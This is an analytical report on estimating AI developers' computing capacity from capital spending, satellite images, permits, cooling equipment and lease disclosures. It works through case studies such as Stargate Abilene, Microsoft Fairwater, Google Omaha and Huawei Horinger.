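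By October the forecast had fallen again, to about $170 billion. Microsoft had expected to spend more than $50 billion in the September quarter and spent $45.2 billion. It blamed late deliveries of capacity by other companies and said its plans had not changed, according to CNA's *Microsoft's cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears*. The October forecast was a tenth lower than April's, but most of the difference was a change in accounting, and the rest is about the size of the shortfall that Microsoft attributed to delays. Comparing only the two forecasts would therefore overstate the fall in Microsoft's investment.

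Capex can also lag behind construction. Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026) describes a Morgan Stanley analysis, which found that data center developers and suppliers borrow against hyperscalers' promises of future payment, so they can build capacity before the hyperscaler pays anything. Hyperscalers have promised $1.1 trillion for data center leases that have not yet begun. Together with Nvidia and Broadcom, they have also agreed to buy $1.7 trillion of chips, memory, networking gear and other goods. Rijo's *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (2026) reports that Alphabet's filing for the third quarter of 2026 lists $1.08 trillion of commitments, some of them stretching past 2031. These commitments can show growth earlier than capex does, but companies could renegotiate them, and they cover many years.

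### Chip prices and depreciation

Epoch AI's figure for cost per gigawatt is probably too high for companies that design their own chips. At the middle prices in the previous section, a GB200 costs about $14,700 per H100e and a TPUv7 about $5,200. This comparison overstates the TPU's advantage, because the price of a GB200 includes some of the equipment around the chip. Even so, a dollar of Google's chip budget probably buys considerably more compute than a dollar of Meta's. Dividing Alphabet's capex by $38 billion per gigawatt would therefore give too low a ceiling.

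Alphabet's capex also omits some of the TPUs it pays for and some of the compute it uses. Alphabet now sells TPUs to other companies and holds those chips as inventory, which is not part of capex. In the September quarter, higher spending on this inventory reduced its operating cash flow. It also rents capacity from other cloud companies, and the rent is an operating expense.

Rising prices cause an error in the opposite direction. Memory and other components became more expensive in 2026, and Microsoft attributed $25 billion of its original $190 billion forecast to higher component prices. The same equipment and buildings would have cost $165 billion at the old prices, so the increase was 15%. An analyst who divided the full $190 billion by $38 billion per gigawatt would credit Microsoft with an extra 0.7 gigawatts. Epoch AI would have to raise its cost per gigawatt to account for such increases.

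Companies also choose how many years to depreciate their servers over, which determines how quickly the servers lose value in the accounts. This choice doesn't affect capex on servers bought outright, but it does affect estimates of a company's stock of servers that are based on their balance-sheet value. After two years, the same servers, bought for $30 billion, appear at $20 billion if the company depreciates them evenly over six years, and at $18 billion if it does so over five.

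### Owners and tenants

Even with these errors, capex limits how fast a company can plausibly expand the compute it owns. The capex Meta forecasts for 2026 would pay for 3.6 to 3.8 gigawatts at $38 billion per gigawatt. If Meta rented every building and spent all its capex on servers and networks, it could buy about 5.6 gigawatts. An estimate that Meta would add 10 gigawatts of its own chips that year would almost certainly be wrong.

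The limit applies to the whole company, not to its AI laboratory. Alphabet's capex pays for all of Google's own chips, only some of which DeepMind uses. Microsoft's capex is similarly a poor guide to OpenAI's compute. Microsoft said that nearly 90% of its $214 billion in cloud revenue in the year to June 2026 came from customers other than frontier model companies, its term for developers such as OpenAI. That leaves a little over $21 billion from those developers. But Microsoft's cloud revenue includes office software subscriptions, so the developers' share of its AI chips could be much larger than their share of the revenue.

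Anthropic's own capex of $482 million in the first half of 2026 would pay for only about 13 megawatts at Epoch AI's rate. The Indiana campus that Amazon built for Anthropic already had more than 600 megawatts of IT power at the end of 2025.

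## Measuring a data center's power from satellite images and permits, 2025 to 2026

Company accounts and suppliers' sales give totals for whole companies. These totals don't show where the chips are or whether they have power yet, so analysts also estimate the capacity of individual data centers.

For *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz, Sanders and colleagues compiled a dataset of about 500 AI supercomputers that opened between 2019 and early 2025. They counted the AI chips on one campus as a supercomputer if the chips together had at least 1% of the computing power of the world's leading system at the time. To find candidates, they ran automated web searches, used a language model to extract names and chip counts from more than 20,000 websites, and checked the results by hand.

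Owners had reported the power of only 15% of the systems. For the rest, the researchers multiplied the number of chips by each chip's rated power, by 2.03 for other computing equipment, and by the average PUE of AI data centers that year. For Colossus, the leading system in March 2025, with 200,000 Nvidia chips rated at 700 watts each, the calculation was:

- 200,000 × 700 W × 2.03 × 1.10 = 313 MW

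Where owners had reported a figure, its correlation with the calculated one was 0.97. But the systems differ enormously in size, so the correlation can be high even when the calculated figure for a single site has a sizable error.

The main weakness of this approach is that it depends on someone announcing the chips. Pilz and colleagues estimated that they had covered only 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. They found over 40% of Meta's H100s, none of Apple's and less than 4% of Google's TPUs. They also had to use the date of the first public report as the opening date for most systems.

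Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who co-authored the dataset, had argued in late 2024 that it was hard to determine the number of chips, their type or their power consumption from satellite images, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Epoch AI, where some of their co-authors worked, nevertheless made such images central to its next dataset. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* announced this public database of 13 large American sites in November 2025.

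Pilz and colleagues calculated power from a reported number of chips. The hub's researchers usually work in the other direction, estimating power from equipment outside the building and then inferring the number of chips, so they can include a site whose owner has never said how many it holds. They also track each building separately, from cleared land to its estimated opening date.

### Finding a site

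Epoch AI usually learns of a data center from news reports, company announcements, commercial databases or social media posts, which may name only a city or county. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its researchers then search the area in Google Earth and in images from Sentinel-2, a European satellite. Sentinel-2 images are free and frequent, but each pixel is ten meters across, so they show little besides cleared land and large buildings.

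Epoch AI used satellite images to find one of Amazon's sites. Its researchers had read that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, so they searched images of the county and noticed a large area of freshly cleared land. The buildings there matched an Amazon data center they had already identified in Indiana.

Data centers are much harder to find in satellite images without at least a rough location. The Federation of American Scientists considers the images poorly suited to finding them from scratch, because the buildings may look too generic. Epoch AI has found a few by chance. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in New Albany, Ohio, its researchers noticed new Amazon and Microsoft sites in the same business park.

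From above, a data center looks much like a warehouse. Epoch AI distinguishes the two by looking for a combination of cooling units, backup generators and an electrical substation. The cooling units are rectangular boxes with fans on top, around the building or on its roof. The generators are boxes without fans, usually in a row along the building. A substation in the United States is typically a gray slab with transformers and cables on it. A large building with only trucks and loading areas around it is probably a warehouse.

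Identifying this equipment takes sharper images than Sentinel-2 provides. Pixels of 50 centimeters are enough for most of it, but counting the small fans on a chiller requires pixels of 30 centimeters or less. A recent image of that quality costs from hundreds to several thousand dollars, so analysts buy few of them. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* lists only five for one of the world's most important AI data centers. Free Sentinel-2 images help date the changes between them.

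Analysts can also use a series of images to check a company's claims about its progress. On April 21, 2025, Khazna, a data center builder in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structures of its 100 MW data center in Ajman were complete. The Federation of American Scientists compared this with an image from April 3, in which part of the building still had no foundations. The steel frame did not look nearly finished until August. Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures", but its schedule had also slipped. In October 2024 it had promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025, but in the April announcement it said the initial phase would be finished in December 2026.

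### From fans to megawatts

Almost all the electricity a data center uses turns into heat, so the size of its cooling system indicates how much power it can use. To measure that size from above, Epoch AI collected manufacturers' specifications for hundreds of cooling products and fitted statistical relationships between a unit's visible features and how much heat it can remove.

The relevant features depend on the type of cooling. An air-cooled chiller uses a refrigerant to cool water and blows the heat into the air through many small fans. Epoch AI estimates its capacity from the number of fans, which is 24 on each unit in Abilene. A cooling tower removes heat by evaporating water and has a few much larger fans, whose diameter also matters. The unit's floor area can help as well. Once the researchers have a capacity for one unit, they use two formulas:

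- IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of cooling units ÷ cooling overhead
- Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead is necessary because power supplies and lights add to the heat from the chips. The cooling capacity should therefore be higher than the IT power but lower than the total facility power, which includes the electricity that runs the cooling system. This means the overhead must lie between 1 and the peak PUE.

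Suppose an analyst finds 200 MW of cooling at a hyperscaler's site and uses Epoch AI's default peak PUE of 1.2. The IT power is then between 167 and 200 MW, and the total power is between 200 and 240 MW. At another operator's site, where the default is 1.4, the IT power could be as low as 143 MW and the total as high as 280 MW. These ranges would remain even if the analyst measured the cooling exactly, so the analyst also needs a good estimate of the overhead.

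The peak PUE is also uncertain. The Uptime Institute, which surveys the industry, reports an average PUE of 1.44 for data centers of 30 MW or more, while SemiAnalysis has used 1.35 for a typical rented data center with H100s or GB200s. Epoch AI expects peak values to be slightly higher than averages because hot summer days require more cooling, so 1.4 might be a little low. But new AI data centers are probably more efficient than the average site in the Uptime Institute's figures. PUE is generally higher with air cooling than with evaporative cooling, which is more efficient.

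Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, shows how the first step works. One building there has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and the model gives them a total capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit document lists the same equipment at 144,480 gallons of water per minute. By the industry's standard conversion, three gallons per minute correspond to one cooling tower ton, or 4,396 watts:

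- 144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 W = 211.7 MW

The two figures differ by less than 1%, which is good evidence that the model can estimate the size of a cooling tower from its fans. It is weaker evidence about the building's power, because an owner can install more cooling than the computers need.

A cooling unit's capacity also depends on settings such as fan speed, which a still image doesn't show. According to manufacturers' specifications, the true capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's prediction, though Epoch AI's errors have been smaller where it could check them. Because of this uncertainty, Epoch AI trusts estimates based on a known number of chips more than those based on cooling equipment, but it seldom knows the number of chips.

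### Permits, tax agreements and grid filings

For buildings that don't exist yet, analysts rely on companies' public filings, many of which are available online.

Air-quality permits are among the most useful for estimating a data center's power. Almost every data center has diesel generators for power cuts, and because these pollute the air, the owner normally needs a permit that lists their number and capacity. Owners often install enough generators to run the whole site at full load. When they do, the generators' total capacity is a good estimate of the site's peak power.

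However, some owners install far less backup power than that, and Epoch AI finds this increasingly common at the largest AI data centers. One likely reason is that a training run can resume from a saved copy after a power cut, so it needs less protection than a service with customers waiting. An analyst who counted only backup generators would underestimate such a site's power.

Data centers that burn natural gas to make their own electricity need permits for the turbines. Cleanview, a commercial tracker of such projects, says these permits often list turbine models and capacities that the companies' press releases leave out. The applications can also contain blueprints, the planned number of buildings, the address and the owner's name.

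Other documents supply missing details. Epoch AI used a tax abatement agreement to study the Goodnight data center, which the developer Crusoe is building. Filings with Texas's building regulator give expected completion dates. Grid operators publish requests for new connections. In 2024, MISO, which runs the grid in much of the central United States, published requests for many large data centers. These requests describe how much power a customer may eventually want, which can be far more than it uses in the first years.

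What a company builds can differ from what its permits describe. In Memphis, xAI had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at Colossus, but a photographer in a small plane photographed 35 there in spring 2025, according to the Federation of American Scientists. After residents complained, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12. A permit-based estimate of on-site generation would have missed more than half of the turbines that spring.

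At the same site, the local utility had published the capacity of two substations, 8 MW for an old one and 150 MW for a new one. Later images showed a third about as large as the new one, which suggested that it could also supply about 150 MW. The utility confirmed this in May 2025, when it announced that xAI had requested a total of 300 MW, close to the 313 MW that Pilz and colleagues' formula gives.

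Analysts often have fewer documents for data centers outside the United States. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates 170 MW of IT power for a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia from images, the cooling model, company statements and information about chips, but lists no regulatory filings. The equipment can also look different. In China, for example, a rectangular building often covers the substation.

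### Stargate Abilene

The eight-building data center in Abilene, Texas, is the first site of Stargate, OpenAI's program of very large data centers. Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Epoch AI has six estimates of the site's total power, some from direct reports and others from its own models of cooling equipment and chips. The estimates range from 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch AI chose 147 MW as the most trustworthy.

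Different chip counts alone can produce much of that range. Epoch AI assumed about 50,000 GB200s in the first building, while Cheddar's *OpenAI shows off Stargate AI data center in Texas* reported that each building would have about 60,000. With 2,090 watts of IT power per GB200 and a peak PUE of 1.4, these give:

- 50,000 × 2,090 W × 1.4 = 146 MW
- 60,000 × 2,090 W × 1.4 = 176 MW

Crusoe, which also developed this site, reported 103 MW of IT power per building. Epoch AI's 147 MW is 1.43 times as much, close to its default peak PUE for operators that aren't hyperscalers. Cheddar's article also put the power needed for all eight buildings at about 900 MW, or 113 MW each. That is lower than all six of Epoch AI's estimates of total power, so it makes more sense as a rough figure for IT power.

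Eight buildings at 147 MW each come to 1,176 MW. The lowest estimate would give 1,112 MW and the highest 1,520 MW, a difference of more than two buildings' power. In September 2026 Oracle announced that it had delivered six buildings with 618 MW, an average of exactly 103 MW each. This supports Crusoe's figure, but it is not an independent test of the cooling model because both companies were probably quoting the same design capacity.

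The power supply offers another check. The site has a 200 MW substation and a newer 1 GW one, which together could supply 150 MW per building. It also has its own gas power plant, which had 360 MW of capacity by January 2026, according to Cleanview. The plant can run the first buildings before the large substation is ready, so its capacity doesn't necessarily add to the final total. Adding it to the substations' capacity would give 1,560 MW, well above what the buildings are likely to need.

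The first two buildings show why power supply and demand may not match. Epoch AI judged the 200 MW substation sufficient for both, but also estimated that they could draw 294 MW at peak. The gas turbines next to the second building may have covered the difference. Demand would also usually be below the peak, since large AI data centers typically average 60 to 80% of their capacity, according to Epoch AI.

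Epoch AI used images and a state filing to decide when each building opened. In an image from September 26, 2025, cars were parked in neat rows by the first building, while trucks and construction equipment still surrounded the second. For the second building, Epoch AI used December 24, the completion date in the state filing, and a January image was consistent with that date.

Buildings 3 and 4 were harder to date. They looked complete on March 24, 2026, but had fewer cars beside them than the first two. A month later Oracle posted that 200 MW was operating in Abilene, the capacity of only two buildings. Epoch AI therefore assumed that Buildings 3 and 4 opened a month after the post, on May 23.

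Epoch AI estimated opening dates for the last two buildings by analogy. In March, Building 8 looked about as far along as Building 3 had in September. Epoch AI assumed that Building 3 had opened seven months after that, in April, and so estimated that Building 8 would open by early November. Epoch AI now gives a May date for Building 3, which would move the Building 8 estimate to late November by the same reasoning. All eight buildings were standing by March, and the only uncertainty was when the equipment inside would start, which can rarely be determined to within a few weeks from overhead images.

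### Misread and hidden cooling

The cooling model's worst published error was at Fairwater, Microsoft's data center in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin. Epoch AI mistook the cooling equipment for evaporative cooling towers, so the model estimated the site's power at 1.5 GW. The researchers considered that unrealistic for a building that size, and later learned that the units were air-cooled condensers.

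The mistake is understandable because large round fans usually indicate a cooling tower, and Fairwater's cooling system has 172 fans, each twenty feet across, according to PPC Land's *Microsoft builds world's most powerful AI datacenter in Wisconsin*. But more than 90% of the facility uses a closed loop of water that the fans cool without evaporation. Evaporation carries away a lot of heat, so a cooling tower fan can remove much more heat than a fan of the same size that only blows air.

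Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now puts the first building at 369 MW of IT power, or about 440 MW in total at a peak PUE of 1.2. The original result was therefore about three and a half to four times too high. Epoch AI lists images, company statements, regulatory filings and chip information as the basis for the new estimate, and no longer lists the cooling model.

Checking a second source might not have exposed the error. MISO was planning for 1,480 MW of Microsoft demand in Mount Pleasant in 2026, almost exactly the mistaken figure, so an analyst could easily have taken it as confirmation. But MISO's figure covered all of Microsoft's demand in the town, and Epoch AI expects the first two buildings together to need only about 880 MW. Two matching figures are weak evidence unless they cover the same buildings at the same date.

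Fairwater's plans have also changed during construction. Microsoft paused work on the second phase in January 2025. By May 2026, it had regraded part of the land for nine new buildings in place of the original design. Epoch AI now projects 2,263 MW of IT power for the whole site in 2028, assuming each new building takes two years to build. Permits for the original design would do little to help check that projection.

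The cooling model can't estimate power at many of Amazon's sites because the company's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, yet one of these buildings can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips. Analysts have to use other evidence, such as permits, statements about chips, and the backup generators, which are visible from above. Epoch AI expects buildings without obvious outdoor fans to become less practical as chips use more power in the same space.

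### Drones, thermal images and radar

For some sites, Epoch AI also uses video and thermal images from drones, because a photograph of a finished building doesn't show whether the computers inside are running. Drones fly low enough to capture individual pieces of equipment, and the thermal images show the heat that equipment gives off. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* combines drone images with the cooling model to estimate 636 MW of IT power at another Microsoft site, in Fayetteville, Georgia.

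SynMax, a company that monitors data centers, flew a thermal drone over the Wisconsin site on August 20, 2026. Only parts of the cooling system serving one hall were warm, so SynMax concluded that the system was running at partial load or still starting up. This is good evidence that computers were operating there, but it is of little use for estimating the hall's maximum power, since cooling systems must handle the hottest days and heaviest workloads and usually run below capacity.

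The Federation of American Scientists also suggests taking thermal images from space. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, can take them at resolutions of up to 3.5 meters. That should be enough to distinguish warm buildings and large equipment from cold ones, though not to count the fans on a chiller. Repeated images could help analysts date a building's opening without relying on parked cars and company posts. The Federation also proposes research on radar, which works through the clouds that block ordinary images, and on sensors that record many more wavelengths of light.

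It also suggests photographing data centers before they have roofs. The layout of the foundations may show how many rows of server racks the owner plans to install, which would give an estimate of capacity that doesn't depend on the cooling equipment. Software that detects data centers automatically would help find unannounced sites, but training it to tell them from other industrial buildings would require a large collection of images.

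The Federation recommends that governments use satellite images to plan energy and monitor data centers abroad, and consider them as one way to verify future international agreements on AI. The International Atomic Energy Agency already has a team that analyzes such images to check compliance with nuclear safeguards. The report's author helped annotate images for Epoch AI's hub, so her support for its methods is not independent. She limits her claims to data centers of at least 50 to 100 MW, because smaller ones can occupy ordinary commercial buildings with none of the usual equipment visible.

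## From a site's power to its chips and its user

To estimate a developer's compute from a site's power, an analyst must also know which chips are inside and whose models they run. Satellite images don't show either, though companies sometimes disclose one or the other. At most sites, Epoch AI infers the chips from what the owner was buying, and at some it can only guess who the user is.

### Inferring the chips

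If a company hasn't named its chips, Epoch AI consults its own estimates of what the owner was buying and allows for a deployment lag of one quarter. It assumes, for example, that a Google building that was running in early 2026 holds a mix of TPUv6es and TPUv7s. It then estimates their number:

- Number of chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

The server overhead covers the processors, memory and networking inside the servers, and the IT overhead covers the computing equipment around them. For Nvidia's chips, Epoch AI calculates the server overhead from data sheets. For other makers' chips, it uses a combined factor of 1.74 from Nvidia's GB200 racks. This assumes that Google's and Amazon's chips need about as much supporting equipment per watt as Nvidia's do.

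The lag between making a chip and installing it matters most just after a new chip comes out. The TPUv7 entered production in the second half of 2025, so a Google building that opened in mid-2026 could hold mostly TPUv7s if chips took one quarter to install, but mostly older chips if they took three or four.

The ownership data also describe whole companies rather than individual sites. Google could send its newest TPUs to a few sites and keep older ones at the rest. The resulting errors would largely cancel in a total for all of Google's sites, but an estimate for any one site could be far off.

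Inferring chips from ownership data could be circular, because the data for xAI, and partly for Amazon, come from Epoch AI's analysis of their data centers. Epoch AI says it infers chips using only the parts of the ownership data that are independent of that analysis. For xAI that leaves little data, so the estimates depend on what the company discloses.

A wrong guess about who owns a site's chips can also lead to a wrong estimate of the chips themselves. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026), a log of changes to the database, gives an example from Cedar Rapids, Iowa, where the developer QTS is building a very large data center. On October 30, 2026, Epoch AI tentatively named Meta as the owner of the chips and cut the site's projected compute from 3.7 to 2.3 million H100e. It made the cut because it now expected the site to have about 200,000 older B300s and fewer of Nvidia's Rubin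 chips, the generation after Blackwell.

### Google Omaha

Google's data center in Omaha has three operating buildings and cleared land for two more. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) estimates that each building has 79 MW of IT power, or 237 MW in total, and that the site has computing power equivalent to 199,000 H100 chips. Even the power estimate involves a judgment. The cooling towers on one building could remove about 211 MW of heat, so Epoch AI must be assuming that much of this capacity is spare.

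The third building is the easiest to reconstruct, because its compute matches that of a building full of TPUv7s. For Lake Mariner, a site with TPUv7s for Anthropic, Epoch AI lists 125,600 chips, 293,000 H100e and 210 MW. That works out at 1,672 watts and 2.33 H100e per chip. At the same rates, Omaha's third building would hold:

- 79 MW ÷ 1,672 W = 47,200 chips
- 47,200 × 2.33 = 110,000 H100e

Epoch AI's figure for the building is 111,000. The first two buildings opened in 2024, and Epoch AI assumes they still contain the TPUs of that time. The table compares the five Omaha buildings with an older building of the same power in nearby Papillion (Epoch AI, *Google Papillion*, 2026).

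| Building | Opening date | H100e in 79 MW | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papillion 1 | January 2023 | 21,000 | 270 |
| Omaha 1 | April 2024 | 40,000 | 510 |
| Omaha 2 | November 2024 | 48,000 | 610 |
| Omaha 3 | June 2026 | 111,000 | 1,410 |
| Omaha 4 | January 2028 (projected) | 304,000 | 3,850 |
| Omaha 5 | July 2028 (projected) | 401,000 | 5,080 |

The estimate depends heavily on which chips the buildings hold. If each of the three operating buildings held chips one row older than Epoch AI assumes, the site would have 109,000 H100e, or 45% less. If the first two held chips one row newer and the third kept its TPUv7s, it would have 270,000, or 36% more. Google could have reached the higher figure by replacing the chips in its 2024 buildings, and overhead images would not show the change.

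Errors in the power estimate have a similar effect. Epoch AI reckons its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. If the chip mix is held fixed, this gives a range of 142,000 to 279,000 H100e for Omaha.

The maker of the chips matters less than their age. Google also buys many Nvidia GPUs. 79 MW of GB200s would provide about 96,000 H100e, only 14% less than Epoch AI's figure for the third building.

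Another Google site shows that the conversion from power to chips can change. Epoch AI's *Google Council Bluffs (East)* (2026), last updated on August 4, gives 339,000 H100e for the same 237 MW. One of its buildings opened on November 19, 2024, the same day as Omaha's second, but Epoch AI credits it with 68,000 H100e, compared with 48,000 for Omaha's. Another opened a week after Omaha's third and is credited with 160,000, compared with 111,000. That is more than the building could hold if filled with TPUv7s at Lake Mariner's rates. Epoch AI probably changed its assumptions about TPUs before it updated the Omaha estimate on September 3. At the later rates, Council Bluffs would have roughly 240,000 H100e, so most of the difference between the two sites comes from the revision.

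### Who uses a site

The best documented users are at Colossus 2, the second Memphis data center of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). SpaceX's prospectus described a first cluster of about 110,000 GB200s, a second of 110,000 GB300s and an expansion of at least 220,000 more GB300s. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) counts each chip as 2.53 H100e, for a total of 1.11 million. The expansion accounts for half of that, and Epoch AI judged from images of the cooling equipment and gas turbines that it was finished by June 2026.

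Epoch AI names three users there: SpaceXAI, Anthropic and Cursor, which makes software for programmers. It doesn't say how much of the site each one uses. If Anthropic used a quarter of the site, it would have 278,000 H100e, and if it used three-quarters, 834,000. The listed user can also be wrong for a given date. In a table of record-holding sites, Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user of the first Colossus data center in September 2024, when the site had 100,000 H100e, but Anthropic only began renting from SpaceX in 2026.

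The evidence for Project Rainier, Amazon's group of data centers for Anthropic, comes mainly from Amazon's statements and the press. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026) names Anthropic without qualification as the user of the Indiana campus, which had 1,037 MW of IT power and 818,000 H100e by October 2026. The head of Amazon's cloud business said in October 2025 that about 500,000 Trainium2s were running in Indiana. Epoch AI estimated the power of the seven buildings then open at 398 MW, enough for about 457,000 chips at 871 watts each, which is within 10% of Amazon's figure.

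That campus held only part of Anthropic's Trainium2s. Later that month, *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that Claude was running on a million of them across three states. Two Amazon sites in Mississippi are likely candidates for some of the rest. *Amazon Madison Mega Site* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates 214,000 H100e at one, and *Amazon Ridgeland* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates 171,000 at the other. Epoch AI considers both likely to be part of Project Rainier, but marks Anthropic as a "speculative" user. Adding both sites would raise the Indiana total by 47%.

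The evidence for Omaha is weaker still. Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind as the site's user but marks this as speculative, and the only document it cites for the site is a draft air permit with details of the cooling towers. DeepMind's estimated share of the chips Google owned at the end of 2025 was about a third. If it used the same share of Omaha, it would have about 66,000 H100e there, but Google could just as well have given it the whole site or none of it.

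Contracts between cloud companies and developers rarely show how much of a site's computing power each developer uses. A company may disclose in its filings what a customer pays and for how long, as SpaceX did for Anthropic, but not how many chips the customer gets in each building. A cloud company can also serve one customer from several sites, or several customers from one site, and move work between them. A building looks the same from outside whichever customer's models are running in it. Even an accurate estimate of a customer's share can soon be out of date if the contract has a short notice period, as the Colossus agreements do.

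### How much of the world's compute the database covers

On November 6, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 45% of the AI compute in operation worldwide, with a 90% interval of 30% to 78%. It calculates this by comparing the combined compute of the sites in the database with its estimate of worldwide chip sales. If 45% is right, the world has 2.2 times as much AI compute as those sites. The interval gives a range of 1.3 to 3.3 times.

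Coverage was about 15% when the database opened in November 2025 with 13 American sites, according to PurePC's *Satelity zdemaskują ukryte fabryki AI*. By September 2026, coverage had reached 44%, with 86 sites. Epoch AI has since listed 96 sites with 15.1 gigawatts of IT power, an average of 157 megawatts each. It counts buildings as one site if they have the same chip owner or facility operator and are less than about 10 kilometers apart.

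Smaller sites account for some of the missing compute. Epoch AI warns that the many data centers under 100 MW could add up to a significant amount, and some are so obscure that they appear in no news report or commercial database. Epoch AI also leaves out most sites that opened before 2024. It includes smaller sites outside the United States than inside it to make coverage more balanced, but many governments don't publish permits online, so there is much less evidence about what owners will build next.

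The 45% is an average for the world, so analysts can't use it to scale up the figure for one developer. A developer with 400,000 H100e at known sites has 889,000 in total if the database covers 45% of its compute, but only 400,000 if all its chips are on one or two famous campuses. A developer that rents part of many small sites could have a large share of its compute in places the database omits, or in buildings that Epoch AI lists under someone else's name.

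Shared sites can lead to an overestimate, because adding up every site a developer uses credits it with other tenants' chips. The Indiana campus and Lake Mariner together give Anthropic 1.1 million H100e, which is a reasonable minimum if it uses all of both sites. Adding the two Mississippi sites and the whole of Colossus 2 would bring the total to 2.6 million. That total is neither a minimum nor a maximum, because it includes other tenants' chips and omits any Anthropic sites missing from the database.

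### Huawei Horinger

The method also works in China, but it involves more guesswork. Ben Cottier of Epoch AI published a report on Huawei's Horinger data center in Inner Mongolia on November 6, 2026. He put its compute at 7% of Colossus 2's, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

Epoch AI could tell from satellite images which buildings were running. Satellites record different colors at slightly different moments, so a spinning fan leaves colored smears. Epoch AI saw these smears on the cooling towers of three buildings, and water vapor above the towers of one of them. For a fourth building, it used a local government announcement that Huawei had completed a construction filing around September 23, and allowed three more months to install the servers.

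The power estimate has some independent support. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that Epoch AI put the capacity of the four buildings at 286 MW and compared it with a 304 MW substation and 230 MW of backup generators. Epoch AI then allowed for empty racks, since racks in the surrounding district, the Horinger New Area, were reportedly about 76% full. That reduces the 286 MW to the 216 MW of IT power that Epoch AI expects from the four buildings, including 170 MW from the three already running. Huawei's own racks may be fuller or emptier than the district's average.

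The evidence about the chips is weaker. Epoch AI inferred about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs from Huawei's sales, allowing for an installation lag, and converted them to 81,000 H100e. But other analysts' counts of Huawei's production differ fourfold, and Epoch AI assigns all of Huawei's chips to Chinese customers as a group, so its ownership data can't show how many Huawei kept for its own data centers. The substation and generators would look the same whatever chips the site used, so they can't be used to identify the chips.

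Epoch AI's revised estimate for another Huawei site, in Wuhu, shows how large the error can be. On the day the Horinger report came out, Epoch AI cut its estimate for Wuhu from 97,000 to 53,000 H100e, while its power estimate fell only from 199 to 197 MW. It had assumed the site held about 100,000 Ascend 910Cs. It now assumes 22,800, along with 910Bs, newer Ascend 950PRs and 83,600 of Nvidia's H20s. The H20s make up almost half the chips but count as only 0.15 H100e each.

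The chips also explain most of the gap between Horinger and Colossus 2. Horinger has 18% as much IT power, but only about 480 H100e per megawatt, compared with 1,180 at Colossus 2. Xataka concludes that China is short of chips rather than electricity. The empty racks are consistent with this, but one campus is limited evidence about a whole country. Epoch AI also assumed the type of chip instead of observing it.

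In China, even a site's owner can be uncertain. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) estimates 123,000 H100e at another site in Inner Mongolia, but lists ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, only as a speculative owner and user. The estimates for this site, Horinger, Wuhu and a fourth site that opened in November add up to about 305,000 H100e. That is 11% of ChinaTalk's estimate of 2.8 million for Chinese companies, which ChinaTalk considers accurate only to within an order of magnitude.

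## Leases and special purpose vehicles since 2025

A company can commit to a data center years before the site appears in its capital spending or in a satellite image. Under American accounting rules, a tenant records a lease as a liability only when the term begins, normally when the landlord hands over the building. Until then the lease is called uncommenced, and the tenant includes it in a total disclosed in a note to its accounts, but not yet in its debt or capital spending.

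In February 2026, the rating agency Moody's wrote in *Hyperscalers' reported AI-related lease commitments may understate economic risk* that hyperscalers would not take control of some of their leased data centers for another two to three years. They generally buy the chips only when they take control, so most of the spending on a leased site can come well after they sign the lease.

Moody's counted $662 billion of uncommenced leases at Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle at the end of 2025, up from $231 billion a year earlier. Leases that had already begun came to another $307 billion. Benzinga's *Data Center Leases Top $850 Billion as Meta, Microsoft, Oracle Lead Record* (2026) gave a higher figure in July, and by August a Morgan Stanley analysis described by Axios put uncommenced leases at $1.1 trillion. Microsoft's uncommenced leases rose from $92.7 billion to $329.1 billion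 in one fiscal year, according to the credit news service 9fin. These totals cover only hyperscalers, so they exclude the $321.4 billion of leases that Anthropic had signed.

The totals add up every future payment at face value. When a lease begins, the tenant records only the present value of the payments, which is much smaller for a long lease. A 20-year lease at $3.4 billion a year totals $68 billion, but at an interest rate of 6% it would add about $39 billion to the tenant's liabilities. The hyperscalers' debts will therefore rise by much less than $1.1 trillion when these leases begin.

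### Meta's lease notes

Meta's commitments have grown quickly, according to its filings. The table gives its uncommenced leases at the end of each quarter. The first three figures come from the data site OpenCapital, the March 2026 figure from Meta's *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026), and the June figure from Arkolith's *Meta's $279B AI Leases Test the Balance Sheet* (2026).

| Date | Uncommenced leases |
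|---|---|
| March 31, 2025 | $35.3 billion |
| June 30, 2025 | $52.6 billion |
| September 30, 2025 | $58.1 billion |
| December 31, 2025 | About $104 billion |
| March 31, 2026 | $182.9 billion |
| June 30, 2026 | $279.0 billion |

In July 2026 Meta signed about $68 billion more, which explains the $347 billion figure in The Business Times' *The huge lurking leverage of AI hyperscalers*.

The total rose by $96 billion between March and June 2026. Leases drop out of it when they begin, so Meta probably signed somewhat more than that in those three months. Its capex in the following quarter was $34.9 billion. The two amounts aren't directly comparable, because Meta will pay the rent over many years, but an analyst who watched only capex would have missed most of the expansion. Because leases drop out when they begin, a fall in the total might mean that many data centers had opened, adding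 to Meta's compute. To distinguish this from a slowdown, an analyst also has to check whether the lease liabilities on the balance sheet rose.

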